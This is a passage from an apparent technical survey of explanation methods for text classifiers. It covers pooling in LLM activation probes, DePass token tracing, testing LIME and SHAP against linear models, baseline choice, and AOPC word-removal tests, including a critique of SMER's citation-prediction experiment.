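Other researchers keep the full context and accept position scores. A linear probe is a linear scorer trained on a language model's internal vectors without changing the model. It requires little extra computation when the model is already running for another purpose, because the vectors have already been computed.

Mean pooling would give such a probe exact position scores, but it isn't always the most accurate method. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a fairly small language model. The probes pooled first over the tokens in each layer and then over the layers.

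| Accuracy (%) | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotion in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum pooling | 94.07 | 92.29 | 69.18 |
| Simple attention pooling | 95.05 | 94.42 | 84.58 |
| Multi-head attention, then pooling | 95.15 | 95.39 | 87.68 |

The choice matters little for classifying reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but a great deal for classifying emotions. The first row doesn't isolate the mean, because Meyoyan and Del Corro tuned the choice between mean and maximum. The attention probe also learned which layers to use, so some of the 15-point gain on emotions may come from layer selection rather than from how the probe pools tokens.

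Attention pooling with a linear scorer still gives an exact sum over tokens and layers, so the simple attention probe could have produced token scores too. Meyoyan and Del Corro instead analysed the layer weights. On a test for toxic prompts, the probe spread its weight over the later layers for prompts it classified as toxic and concentrated it on the last two for harmless ones. These weights give some indication of where in the network the probe's evidence comes from, but not of which words supplied it.

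*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) found no single best pooling method. The study used four language models to classify sentences from company reports and news by whether they concerned environmental, social or governance matters. The best probe for environmental sentences used only the last token and was right on 95.1%. Maximum pooling was best for social (92.2%) and governance sentences (86.4%). A linear model with a fixed coefficient for each word and word pair, applied to their weighted counts, reached 88.3% on environmental sentences, 86.5% on social and 85.6% on governance, where it was less than one percentage point behind the best probe.

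The last-token probe is an extreme case of exactness over positions because its exact sum has only one term. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside a prompt that ended with words such as "Final answer:", so the probe's only vector came from a position after the sentence, and the term belongs to the prompt.

Mean pooling had the highest validation accuracy in only one of the twelve combinations of model and topic, but it was best at measuring how much of a text concerned a topic. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with different numbers of relevant sentences and compared those numbers with the probes' scores. The rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for mean pooling, and 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever pooling had been most accurate on single sentences. An average should rise with the number of relevant sentences if each sentence's scores stay mostly the same when its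 neighbours change, but the test is a weak check on that condition because a rank correlation can be high even when context shifts the scores considerably. The study used the scores to measure sentences and paragraphs and did not use them to mark individual words.

Results in other papers are just as mixed. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), mean pooling consistently beat the alternatives when probes on two small models judged how informative answers to mathematics problems were. In *Error Understanding in Program Code* (2026), where a linear scorer identifies programming errors, maximum pooling beat mean pooling by 0.009 and attention pooling by 0.011 on an F1 scale from 0 to 1. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) takes the maximum over token scores instead of over coordinates. This method did worse than using the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10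 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses token scores as explanations. Its mean-pooled probes score every token and then average the scores, and a heatmap colours each token by its score. The heatmap accurately shows which tokens the probe's score comes from, but a token may be strongly coloured because of earlier words, as "good" is in "not good".

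As in the additive design for tissue slides, the position scores needn't be linear. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) includes a probe that multiplies pairs of values within each token's vector and averages the products over the text. Its score is still an exact average over positions.

### From positions back to words

To find what each word contributed, we have to follow the vectors back through the language model. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this by splitting every vector into one part per input token. At the start, each position's vector belongs entirely to its own token. Attention then mixes the positions, and DePass mixes the parts with the same attention weights. When the network rescales a vector, DePass rescales all its parts by the same factor. The network's nonlinear units, called neurons, need an extra rule. DePass divides each neuron's output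 among the tokens according to how strongly their parts activated it.

The parts always add up to the original vector, so a linear probe's score at any position splits exactly among the input tokens. With mean pooling, we can then average each token's parts over all positions. Here is how such a split might look for "not good":

| | Part from "not" | Part from "good" | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
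| Position of "not" | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Position of "good" | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | −3.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

"Good" now has a positive contribution, although the score at its position is negative.

As in SMER, the error in the total is zero by construction, which doesn't show that the split among words is right. One weakness is the use of softmax to divide a neuron's output among the words. Suppose one word adds 2 to a neuron's input and 99 other words add nothing. The word that activated the neuron gets e²/(e² + 99), or about 7% of its output, and the others share the remaining 93%. Hong and colleagues compare softmax with other rules in an appendix, but the network doesn't determine which rule to use.

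DePass also treats the attention weights as constants, although they depend on the words. If "not" matters mainly because it changes how much attention another word receives, the split misses that effect. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, tried to measure what an earlier method of this kind leaves out. They compared how sensitive a model was to its input through the attention weights and rescaling factors, which the method treats as constants, and through everything else. For brief film reviews, the average sensitivities were 0.0006 through the quantities treated as constants and 10.35 through everything else. For machine translation, they were 2.26 and 15.05. By this measure, the omission is negligible in classification but not in translation. The measure probably understates the omission, because neither figure includes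 effects that pass through an attention weight in one layer and ordinary values in the next. Sensitivity to tiny changes may also poorly predict the effect of deleting a whole word.

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes integrated Jacobians, which explain the similarity between two texts by adding up the effects of many small steps from an uninformative reference text to the actual one. This method doesn't freeze attention. Its exact version guarantees that the contributions add up to the similarity score, but requires fine-tuning the language model first. An approximate version works on an unmodified model.

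Hong and colleagues compared traced contributions with position scores. They gave language models questions together with false information, and trained a linear probe to detect untruthful content in the models' vectors. An existing method, TACS, masks the tokens at the positions that such a probe scores as untruthful. DePass masks the tokens that contributed most to the untruthful scores, wherever those scores appeared. Both methods masked the same number of tokens.

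| Correct answers (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60.63 | 83.60 | 71.24 |
| With false information | 3.30 | 70.26 | 46.14 |
| Masked by position (TACS) | 16.03 | 71.48 | 60.10 |
| Masked by traced contribution (DePass) | 59.16 | 76.62 | 51.90 |

Tracing did better in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, often by a wide margin on CounterFact. Both exceptions were Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA. The results suggest that tracing is better at finding the misleading words. But the test measured the language model's answers, not the probe's score, so it doesn't show how accurately DePass divides that score among those words.

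## Experiments in which the true contributions are known

Methods such as DePass are hard to check because nobody knows the correct way to split a transformer's score among the input words. In a linear model that predicts from a table of data, however, each input contributes its coefficient times its value, which anyone can calculate. Researchers therefore run LIME or SHAP on a linear model as if it were a black box and compare the results with the known contributions. The comparison is informative only if both sets of contributions are measured from the same baseline, and in the main experiments they often were not.

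### Marking LIME and SHAP against a linear model

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, trained logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers on 20 tabular datasets, including data on medical records, bank customers and Titanic passengers. They explained the log-odds rather than the probability because the log-odds are a sum with one term per input. For each test case, they ranked the inputs once by the absolute size of these terms and once by the scores from the explanation method. They then measured the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

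In the ten-word dataset of Leemann and colleagues, the known weights were properties of the data, and a network trained on that data might not have learned them. Here the true contributions come from the trained model.

Besides LIME and SHAP, the study tested local permutation importance. This method replaces one input's value with the values from all the other rows in turn and averages the change in the log-odds. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, repeated the work on the same 20 tables and added linear regression on 20 others. The average correlations were:

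| | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2021 | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression, 2023 | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes, 2021 | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes, 2023 | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |
| Linear regression, 2023 | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |

Rahnama summarizes the work in *Evaluating Local Explanations with MIAS* and counts an average above 0.7 as faithful. By that standard, LIME and SHAP are faithful for linear regression but not for either classifier. The 2023 paper concludes that nobody should trust them for high-stakes classification in their current state. Permutation importance surprisingly did best in the 2021 paper, but in 2023 the three methods did not differ significantly on logistic regression (p = 0.83).

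### The same formula with different marks

The gap between linear and logistic regression is suspicious, because the experiment gave LIME and SHAP the log-odds, which for two classes are a linear function of the inputs, as the output of a linear regression is. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have more complex decision boundaries, or that LIME and SHAP do poorly because they fit a linear regression to probabilities. Neither explanation applies to log-odds, so the cause must lie in the data or in the comparison.

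The published results suggest that categorical inputs, such as occupation or marital status, explain the low correlations for logistic regression. Six of the 20 classification datasets contain only numbers. On those, the 2023 correlations for logistic regression average 0.84 for LIME (close to its 0.885 for linear regression) and 0.68 for SHAP. On the 14 datasets with categorical inputs, both averages are about 0.01.

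The two versions of the study also differ mainly on these 14 tables. On the six all-number tables, the results for permutation importance are identical to three decimals in both versions, but its average on the other 14 fell from 0.48 to 0.03. The fall in the overall average is therefore weak evidence about permutation importance itself.

The problem may come partly from how the researchers coded categories. They gave each category a column that is 1 for cases in the category and 0 for all others. Suppose a category has a coefficient of 2 and covers 40% of the rows. For a person outside it, the key gives 2 × 0 = 0, but a method that measures from the average row gives 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8. A table with many categories has many such columns, and the key assigns zero to all of them. Still, the average correlation was almost exactly zero for three different methods, as it would be if the orders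 were unrelated, so an error in matching the columns is also possible.

### More samples would not close the gap

LIME and SHAP both used 5,000 samples per explanation, and sampling error can be ruled out almost entirely as the cause of SHAP's inaccuracy. When the model is linear, switching an input on or off changes the output by a fixed amount, so each sample gives an equation without noise. Once there are enough different samples to solve the equations, more samples add nothing. Rahnama and colleagues found that SHAP's correlation for linear regression stayed constant at every sample size they tried. For the classifiers, correlations rose up to 5,000 samples but fell sharply on two tables between 5,000 and 7,000, whereas sampling error normally shrinks as samples are added.

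LIME has sampling noise, but it also estimates something other than the true contributions. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default software for tables, which divides each numerical input into four ranges and estimates how much it matters that a value lies in its range. They prove that, for a linear model, this estimate is proportional to the model's coefficient for that input and is the same for every value in a range. Two patients whose values all fall in the same ranges therefore get the same explanation, apart from noise, even though their true contributions differ.

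### Where zero is

The answer key measures every contribution from an input value of zero. SHAP measures from the average of a background dataset, and permutation importance measures from the average row. As with naive Bayes earlier, subtracting each input's average can change the ranking of the inputs.

Rescaling the data moves the zero point, and Rahnama and colleagues found that it changed the results for logistic regression considerably, although it hardly affected the accuracy of most models:

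| Scaling | Value that becomes zero | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mean | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Min–max | Minimum | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Robust | Median | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |

Permutation importance did best when zero was the mean, which is the point it measures from. SHAP did best with robust scaling, which puts zero at the median. Its correlation was then between 0.96 and 0.99 on five tables, including one of spam emails on which it had reached only 0.244 with standard scaling. We would expect this if SHAP's background was close to the median. The spam result with min–max scaling, which puts zero at the minimum, also fits this explanation. Most of the inputs are word frequencies that are zero in most emails, so the minimum and the median nearly coincide, and SHAP's correlation was also high, at 0.883.

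Rahnama and colleagues leave open why scaling matters for logistic regression but not for naive Bayes, where permutation importance scored 0.629, 0.626 and 0.628. One explanation is that scaling moves the zero point used as the baseline, which changes the true contributions for logistic regression but not for naive Bayes. A naive Bayes contribution compares how probable a value is in each class, and shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change that comparison.

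For a linear model, permutation importance is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's average value and its actual value. Standard scaling makes the average zero, so on a two-class table of numbers the absolute values of permutation importance should match the key perfectly. The published correlations on the five such tables range from 0.55 to 0.80. Sampling error can't be responsible, because shuffling a column does not change its average. Some of the shortfall must therefore come from the comparison rather than the baseline, and the same problem probably lowered the scores of LIME and SHAP too.

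### Ranking by absolute size

Comparing absolute values makes the marks even more sensitive to the baseline. For a four-word document discussed earlier, two of the exact sets of contributions were 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 and −0.25, with the intercept spread over the words, and 0.70, 0.20, −0.05 and −0.55, relative to an average word. Both sets put the words in the same order from most to least favourable, so their ordinary rank correlation is 1. By absolute size, the fourth word ties for last in the first set but comes second in the other. The correlation then falls to 0.63, so two exact explanations of the same score would fail the 0.7 standard when marked against each other.

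Rahnama and colleagues defend absolute values by arguing that software usually presents explanations as a short list of the largest ones. This is a fair reason to test what users see, but a low score can then reflect a different baseline rather than a mistake about the model.

### Is there only one true decomposition?

Rahnama and colleagues anticipate the objection that infinitely many sets of contributions add up to the same score. They reply that the model computes the score from only one of these sets, the terms of the log-odds.

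Their own example shows the limits of this reply. A logistic regression has two inputs that are either 0 or 1, a coefficient of 0.422 for each and an intercept of 0.69. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the log-odds are 0.69 + 0.422 + 0 = 1.112, so only the first input contributes. Suppose a programmer subtracts 0.5 from both inputs and raises the intercept by 0.422 to compensate. The model's output is the same in every case, but the contributions become 0.211 and −0.211. The second input now counts against the category instead of contributing nothing, only because "off" is coded as −0.5 rather than 0.

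Requiring the true explanation to follow the model's own arithmetic would rule out word scores for averaged embeddings, because SMER's classifier multiplies its weights by embedding coordinates that people can't interpret. It makes more sense to treat the known contributions as correct for a stated baseline, and to score a method only after converting its numbers to that baseline.

The choice also affects other tests. On a table of breast cancer data, Rahnama and colleagues replaced the inputs that each method ranked highest and measured how far the output moved. Permutation importance scored 73.3, LIME 23.8 and SHAP 13.7 (higher is better), even though permutation importance had the lowest correlation with the key, at 0.803, compared with 0.882 for LIME and 0.871 for SHAP. A test like this favours permutation importance if it replaces inputs with their averages, because permutation importance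 measures the effect of almost the same replacement.

### LIME's constant of 1.36

Mardaoui and Garreau took a different route and worked out mathematically what LIME returns for a linear text model. Their model uses TF-IDF vectors, a kind of bag of words in which each count is multiplied by a weight for the word's rarity and the whole vector is then scaled to length 1. For a long text, they find that

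LIME's coefficient ≈ 1.36 × the model's coefficient × the word's TF-IDF value.

The 1.36 comes from the scaling. When LIME deletes words, the vector gets shorter, and scaling it back to length 1 increases the values of the words that remain. LIME chooses the number of deletions evenly between one word and all of them. A given word therefore survives in about half of the shortened texts, and two given words both survive in about a third. If LIME weights all the shortened texts equally, the coefficient of word j in a long text is approximately

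6 × E[zⱼf] − 6 × (the average of E[zₖf] over the other words k),

where f is the model's score, zⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if not, and E is the average over the shortened texts. Suppose word j contributes c to the score of the full text and the other words contribute nothing. Without the scaling, the first term would be 6 × ½ × c = 3c and the second 6 × ⅓ × c = 2c. The difference is c, which is the right answer.

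The scaling increases both terms. Texts that keep word j have lost an average of one third of their squared length, so the word's value rises by a factor of 1/√(2/3), or 1.22. Texts that keep both word j and another given word have lost an average of one quarter, so the factor is 1/√(3/4), or 1.15. The result is 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

Mardaoui and Garreau compared this prediction with 100 runs of LIME, each with 5,000 samples, on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words, and the match was very good. The experiment matters because their formal guarantee is so loose that, at LIME's default settings, it would require more than 10⁸⁰ samples for a text of that length.

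The match is also partly luck, because the derivation takes two shortcuts. It ignores the extra weight that LIME gives to texts with few words removed, and it replaces the average of the scaling factors with the factor for an average text. For a long text whose words have equal TF-IDF values, correcting only the second shortcut gives a constant of 1.6, while correcting both gives about 1.3, close to the published figure.

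A constant factor would be harmless because it would not change the order or proportions of the words' contributions. However, the formula also omits a small error for each word, and these errors add up if most contributions have the same sign. Deleting any word increases the values of all the others, which makes every word look less useful in LIME's explanation. In a long text with equal TF-IDF values, LIME in effect subtracts half of the average contribution from each word's contribution before multiplying by the constant. Mardaoui and Garreau drew their model's coefficients from a normal distribution. If it was centred on zero, as is usual, the positive and negative errors would largely have cancelled.

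### What LIME returns for averaged embeddings

The same reasoning gives a simpler result for SMER's classifier. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations, and that a model with a constant output gives every word a coefficient of zero. Now write each word score as the document's logit plus a deviation. The first part is the same for every word, so it acts as a constant model and contributes nothing. The deviations add up to zero, and LIME's sampling treats all words alike, so each word's coefficient is its own deviation times a common factor:

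LIME's coefficient ∝ λ(w) − λ(A).

This holds when LIME explains the logit of a text without repeated words and has enough samples. It leaves out the case in which LIME deletes every word, which the default weighting makes negligible.

For "slow but moving film", with word scores of −3, 0, 6 and 1 and a logit of 1, LIME's coefficients are in the proportions −4, −1, 5 and 0. Deleting each word on its own changed the logit by 1.33, 0.33, −1.67 and 0, so the coefficients are proportional to the removal effects with the signs reversed. They don't add up to the logit, but unlike the word scores or their shares, they predict the effect of deleting a single word.

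If LIME's word ranking were compared with a ranking of SMER's word scores by absolute size, the rank correlation would be 0.8, because LIME places "but" ahead of "film". The comparison would penalize LIME for this difference even though LIME correctly measures a different quantity. This result does not carry over to LIME's default use on classifiers, where it explains the probability, because the logistic function transforms the scores nonlinearly.

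### A linear key for a language model's reasons

Researchers have also used linear models to judge explanations that language models write. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to classify texts and give its reasons. The texts were 25,000 film reviews, 7,458 news articles and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. Patil then trained separate linear classifiers on TF-IDF vectors for the same tasks. For each text, a word's contribution was its TF-IDF value times its coefficient. The five largest positive contributions marked the supporting words or word pairs, and the five most negative ones marked the contradicting ones. The test was how many of each appeared in DeepSeek's explanation. With logistic regression as the key, the average shares were:

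| | Film reviews | News | Short descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting words, DeepSeek right | 27.7% | 53.4% | 51.5% |
| Supporting words, DeepSeek wrong | 21.2% | 47.2% | 30.2% |
| Contradicting words, DeepSeek right | 13.0% | 15.4% | 12.0% |
| Contradicting words, DeepSeek wrong | 19.8% | 24.7% | 21.1% |

When DeepSeek was wrong, its explanations included fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones. Patil found the same pattern with a second type of linear classifier and with three or seven words instead of five. The explanations evidently have some connection to words that predict the label.

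DeepSeek's explanations could show this pattern, however, even if they described its decisions perfectly. In the experiments, a word counted as "supporting" if it supported the class that the linear classifier predicted, which was not necessarily the class that DeepSeek chose. For example, the linear classifier might label an article about a football club's bankruptcy as business, while DeepSeek labels it as sport. If DeepSeek's explanation cites "stadium" and "striker", these words count as contradicting, although they support DeepSeek's own answer. Such disagreements are likely to be more common when DeepSeek is wrong, so part of the asymmetry may come from how "supporting" was defined.

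The two models may choose the same label for different reasons. The linear classifier can represent "not good" only as a word pair with its own coefficient, while a language model can use the whole sentence. A low share of supporting words might mean that DeepSeek's explanation was false, that DeepSeek relied on other evidence, or that it paraphrased the review. Patil therefore describes the measure as agreement with outside evidence, not as faithfulness to DeepSeek's internal process.

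Patil did check whether the chosen words mattered to DeepSeek, by removing them from the news articles and asking for new labels. DeepSeek's accuracy was 84.7% on the unaltered articles, 84.8% without the supporting words, 85.4% without randomly chosen words and 87.7% without the contradicting words. The last figure suggests that the contradicting words misled DeepSeek in some articles. But removing the supporting words, which counted most for the linear classifier's answer, barely changed DeepSeek's overall accuracy.

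## Removing words from real documents

Real documents don't come with correct explanations to compare against, so researchers usually test explanations by removing words and recording how the model's output changes, as Patil did with DeepSeek. For a classifier that averages static word vectors, we can calculate the effect of every removal in advance, so we can also work out how useful such a test is.

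### What the algebra predicts

Deleting a word from an average doesn't lower the logit by that word's contribution, because the text also gets shorter. In a document A with N words, deleting word k leaves a total score of Nλ(A) − λ(wₖ) to share among N − 1 words. The logit therefore falls by

(λ(wₖ) − λ(A))/(N − 1).

Deleting a word lowers the logit only if the word scores above the document's average. In the earlier document, the words score 4, 2, 1 and −1, the intercept is 0.5 and the logit is 1.5. The third word's contribution is positive (0.125 with the intercept kept separate), but deleting it raises the logit to 1.67 because the other three words have a higher average.

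Some researchers keep the length fixed instead. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) "delete" a word from a neural network's input by setting its vector to zero. If we do this to an averaging classifier and still divide by N, the logit falls by (λ(wₖ) − b)/N, where b is the intercept. This drop is exactly the word's contribution when the intercept is counted separately.

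| Word score | Contribution, intercept apart | Fall in logit, vector set to zero | Fall in logit, word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.17 |
| −1 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.83 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The effects of single deletions always add up to zero because they measure deviations from the document's own average, so deleting a random word leaves the logit unchanged on average. In this document, setting a random word's vector to zero would instead lower the logit by 0.25 on average.

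The effect of deleting several words together is also not the sum of their separate effects. Deleting m words whose average score is s lowers the logit by m(s − λ(A))/(N − m). Deleting the first two words together lowers the logit by 1.5, whereas their separate effects add up to 1. By the same formula, deleting a few words from a long text changes the logit little. If a 200-word abstract has a logit of 0 and its ten highest-scoring words average 3, deleting all ten lowers the logit by 0.16 and the probability from 0.50 to 0.46.

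### The perturbation curve

The standard removal test comes from research on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to compare heatmaps that mark the parts of a picture a network relies on. They divided each picture into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random values, starting with the one that the heatmap ranked highest. After each step they recorded the network's score for the class it had predicted. A good heatmap should make the score drop quickly. They summarised the drop as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

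AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ (original score − score after k removals), for k = 0 to L,

averaged over all the pictures. The AOPC is therefore just the average fall in the score over the steps.

The next table applies the formula to the logit of "slow but moving film", which is 1. The words score −3, 0, 6 and 1. One order follows these scores, and the other follows the absolute size of the words' Shapley values, which are −1.94, −0.11, 3.56 and 0.50.

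| Words removed | Next word by word score | Total fall | Next word by absolute Shapley value | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | moving | 1.67 | moving | 1.67 |
| 2 | film | 2.50 | slow | 0.50 |
| 3 | but | 4.00 | film | 1.00 |
| AOPC | | 2.04 | | 0.79 |

Removing words from highest score to lowest leaves the remaining words with the lowest possible average score after any number of removals. Because the logistic function is increasing, this order also produces the largest possible fall in probability. For this classifier, an AOPC test that deletes words one at a time therefore measures how close a ranking comes to the ranking by word score.

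The Shapley values did badly only because the table uses their absolute values. With the signs restored, they rank the words in the same order as the word scores and have the same AOPC.

### One ranking for every document

SMER gives each word in the vocabulary a single score, so Dvořáčková and colleagues needed a version of the test for global rankings. They took one from *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019). This version, called AOPCglobal, removes words from every document in the order of a single list. At step k, each document loses the k of its own words that rank highest on the list.

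LIME explains each document separately, so producing a single list of words requires merging the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed adding up the absolute values of a word's coefficients over all documents and taking the square root of the sum. Van der Linden and colleagues call this global LIME importance. Because a word like "the" can rank high on this measure just by being frequent, they also tried averaging a word's absolute coefficients over only the documents in which it has one.

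They tested both lists on two networks, one that classified 3,000 sentences from reviews as favourable or unfavourable and one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Removing words by global LIME importance worked only slightly better than removing them at random, and the first few removals had no more effect than random ones. The averaged version did clearly better on both tasks. Both lists came from the same LIME explanations, so the difference was due entirely to how the explanations were merged.

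### SMER's removal experiment

In April 2022, Dvořáčková and colleagues downloaded a copy of CORD-19 containing 992,921 papers. They dropped duplicates, near-empty abstracts and texts in other languages, which left about 476,000. They then converted the abstracts to lower case, removed most punctuation and reduced words to their root forms.

The removal experiment used papers published in 2019 and 2020, labelled by their citations in 2021. The word vectors came from skip-gram, a version of word2vec that learns a word's vector by predicting the words around it, here within a window of ten. The classifier was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

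They then removed from zero to ten words, recorded the average fall in the classifier's probability and computed the area under the resulting curve:

| Ranking | Area |
|---|---|
| SMER word scores | 0.50 |
| Averaged LIME | 0.48 |
| SHAP | 0.33 |
| Decision tree imitating the classifier | 0.27 |
| Global LIME | 0.26 |
| Random | 0 |

The researchers also repeated the comparison between SMER and LIME on IMDB film reviews, to check whether the finding extended beyond research abstracts. *How AI Identifies Words That Predict Higher Citation Rates of Research Articles*, from Prague University of Economics and Business, reports that SMER identified important words most accurately in the experiment.

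If the horizontal axis counts removed words, dividing an area by 10 gives the average drop in probability. For SMER, this is 0.50/10 = 0.05, or about five percentage points, which is 0.2 percentage points more than for averaged LIME.

The algebra implies that random deletions leave the average logit unchanged, so the random result of zero suggests that the removal code worked as intended.

### Why SMER came first

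SMER's first place is much less informative than it looks. If the curve shows the probability of being highly cited, and the program removes one occurrence of a word at a time, SMER's ranking can't lose, because it is the best possible order for every abstract. The only open question was how far behind the others would finish. (If the program instead removes every occurrence of a word at once, a frequent word with a slightly lower score can be a better first choice, and SMER's order is no longer guaranteed to be best.)

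LIME and SHAP would also have tied with SMER if each abstract had kept its own signed explanation. Both methods treat all the words of a text alike and compare outputs with and without them. By SMER's Proposition 3, replacing a word with a higher-scoring one always raises this classifier's output, so both methods give the higher-scoring word the higher number. If a text has no repeated words and they use enough samples, they therefore rank its words as SMER does, even when they explain the probability instead of the logit.

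The differences in the table must then come from sampling error, repeated words and, above all, how the researchers turned local explanations into global lists. The usual approach is to average the absolute values of each feature's local scores. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues describe this approach as makeshift, because local methods were not designed to give a global view of a model.

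Dvořáčková and colleagues ranked words by their absolute SHAP values. A word that strongly lowers the predicted citations then ranks as high as one that strongly raises them, and when both are removed, their effects largely cancel out. In the film review, ignoring the signs cut the AOPC from 2.04 to 0.79, even though the Shapley values were exact. SHAP's 0.33 may reflect the missing signs more than any fault in the values.

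The sign of a word's relevance also mattered in experiments on a neural network. Arras and colleagues compared LRP, which gives words positive and negative relevance, with sensitivity analysis, which gives only positive values. They removed words from newsgroup posts of at least 100 words by setting the word vectors to zero. When they removed the most relevant words first from correctly classified posts, accuracy fell faster with LRP than with sensitivity analysis. In misclassified posts, removing the words to which LRP gave the lowest relevance for the true topic corrected many of the errors. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random removal in this second test, because its low values identified words with little influence, not words that counted against the true topic.

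The two LIME lists are also defined using absolute values, so the 0.48 for averaged LIME is surprising. Perhaps the largest coefficients in these abstracts were mostly positive, or the code kept the signs. Either would explain why averaged LIME nearly matched the best possible order while SHAP did not.

LIME was also at a disadvantage because Dvořáčková and colleagues limited its explanations to 15 words per abstract, which is more than the default of ten but a small part of most abstracts. Each word's average coefficient therefore covers only the abstracts in which it made the top 15. A word that appears in 100 abstracts but makes the top 15 only once, with a coefficient of 0.05, ranks above a word that makes it all 100 times with a coefficient of 0.04. The researchers also tried other kernel widths and numbers of samples for LIME, but these made no significant difference.

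Merging explanations from texts of different lengths causes further distortion. Deleting a word that scores 3 above the document's average lowers the logit by 0.06 in a text of 51 words and by 0.01 in a text of 301. LIME's coefficients shrink similarly with length, so a word can rise in the merged list just because it tends to occur in short abstracts. SMER avoids this because a word's score doesn't depend on the document. This helps anyone who wants one list for the whole vocabulary, and it may be the experiment's most useful result.

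### Which probability, and how large a lead

Van der Linden and colleagues measure the probability of the class that the model predicted for each document. Dvořáčková and colleagues describe their measure as the change "in the predicted class probabilities", which could mean the same thing or the probability of being highly cited for every document, whichever class the model predicted.

A list of word scores can only be tested fairly against one fixed class, or with the order reversed for documents predicted to be in the other class. Suppose the classifier predicts few citations for an abstract. Removing the abstract's highest-scoring words makes that prediction more confident, so a test of the predicted class would count SMER's removals as failures. These losses would partly cancel SMER's gains on abstracts predicted to get many citations, and its order would no longer be the best one.

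The curve uses probabilities, which change fastest in the middle of their range, so the average mostly reflects abstracts near the borderline between the classes. This can't change which order is best within one abstract, but it can change the gaps between the lists.

The SMER paper gives no measure of uncertainty for SMER's lead of 0.02. Other researchers have reported uncertainty for removal tests. Leemann and colleagues gave standard errors, Arras and colleagues averaged random deletion over ten runs and reported the spread, and van der Linden and colleagues showed the variance of five random runs. An earlier version of the SMER paper, which didn't include SHAP or the decision tree, gave areas of 0.71 for SMER, 0.69 for averaged LIME and 0.33 for global LIME. SMER's lead was again 0.02, but its area differed between the two versions by ten times that amount.

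Resampling the abstracts would show how stable the lead is. But if the conditions for SMER's optimal order hold, the lead can't turn negative in any sample, so a significance test would only check what already follows from the algebra. It also seems doubtful that a lead of 0.2 percentage points matters to anyone.

### Normalising the area

Nobody can say from an AOPC alone whether it is high. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models that each have four inputs, all equal to 1. The coefficients are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1, and in both the true contributions are simply the coefficients. Removing the inputs in order of these contributions gives

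(0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0)/4 = 0.75 for the first model, and

(0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/4 = 0.90 for the second.

Both explanations are perfectly faithful, but the second scores higher because its model relies mainly on one input. The score also depends on how inputs interact. Edin and colleagues built another model whose output depends on whether at least one input of a pair is present, and found that no order could score above 0.6. When the output required both inputs of a pair, the best order scored 0.925.

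Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order can achieve for a given model and text, and to rescale the score so that these limits become 0 and 1:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest)/(highest − lowest).

AOPC limits differ widely between real models. On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues count eleven studies in leading venues that compared unnormalised scores across models.

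Normalisation hardly changed the ranking of explanation methods within one model. On news articles, for instance, the rank correlation between the original and normalised scores was 0.90 for methods but only 0.25 for models. SMER's experiment used a single classifier, so normalisation probably wouldn't reorder its table, but it would show how much room there was for improvement above 0.50.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation for a neural network. An exact search tries every order of removing the words, which means 479 million orders for a 12-word text. Edin and colleagues also offer an approximate search, which took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on BERT. For an averaging classifier, we only need to sort the words by score. Removing them from highest to lowest gives the upper limit, and the reverse order gives the lower limit.

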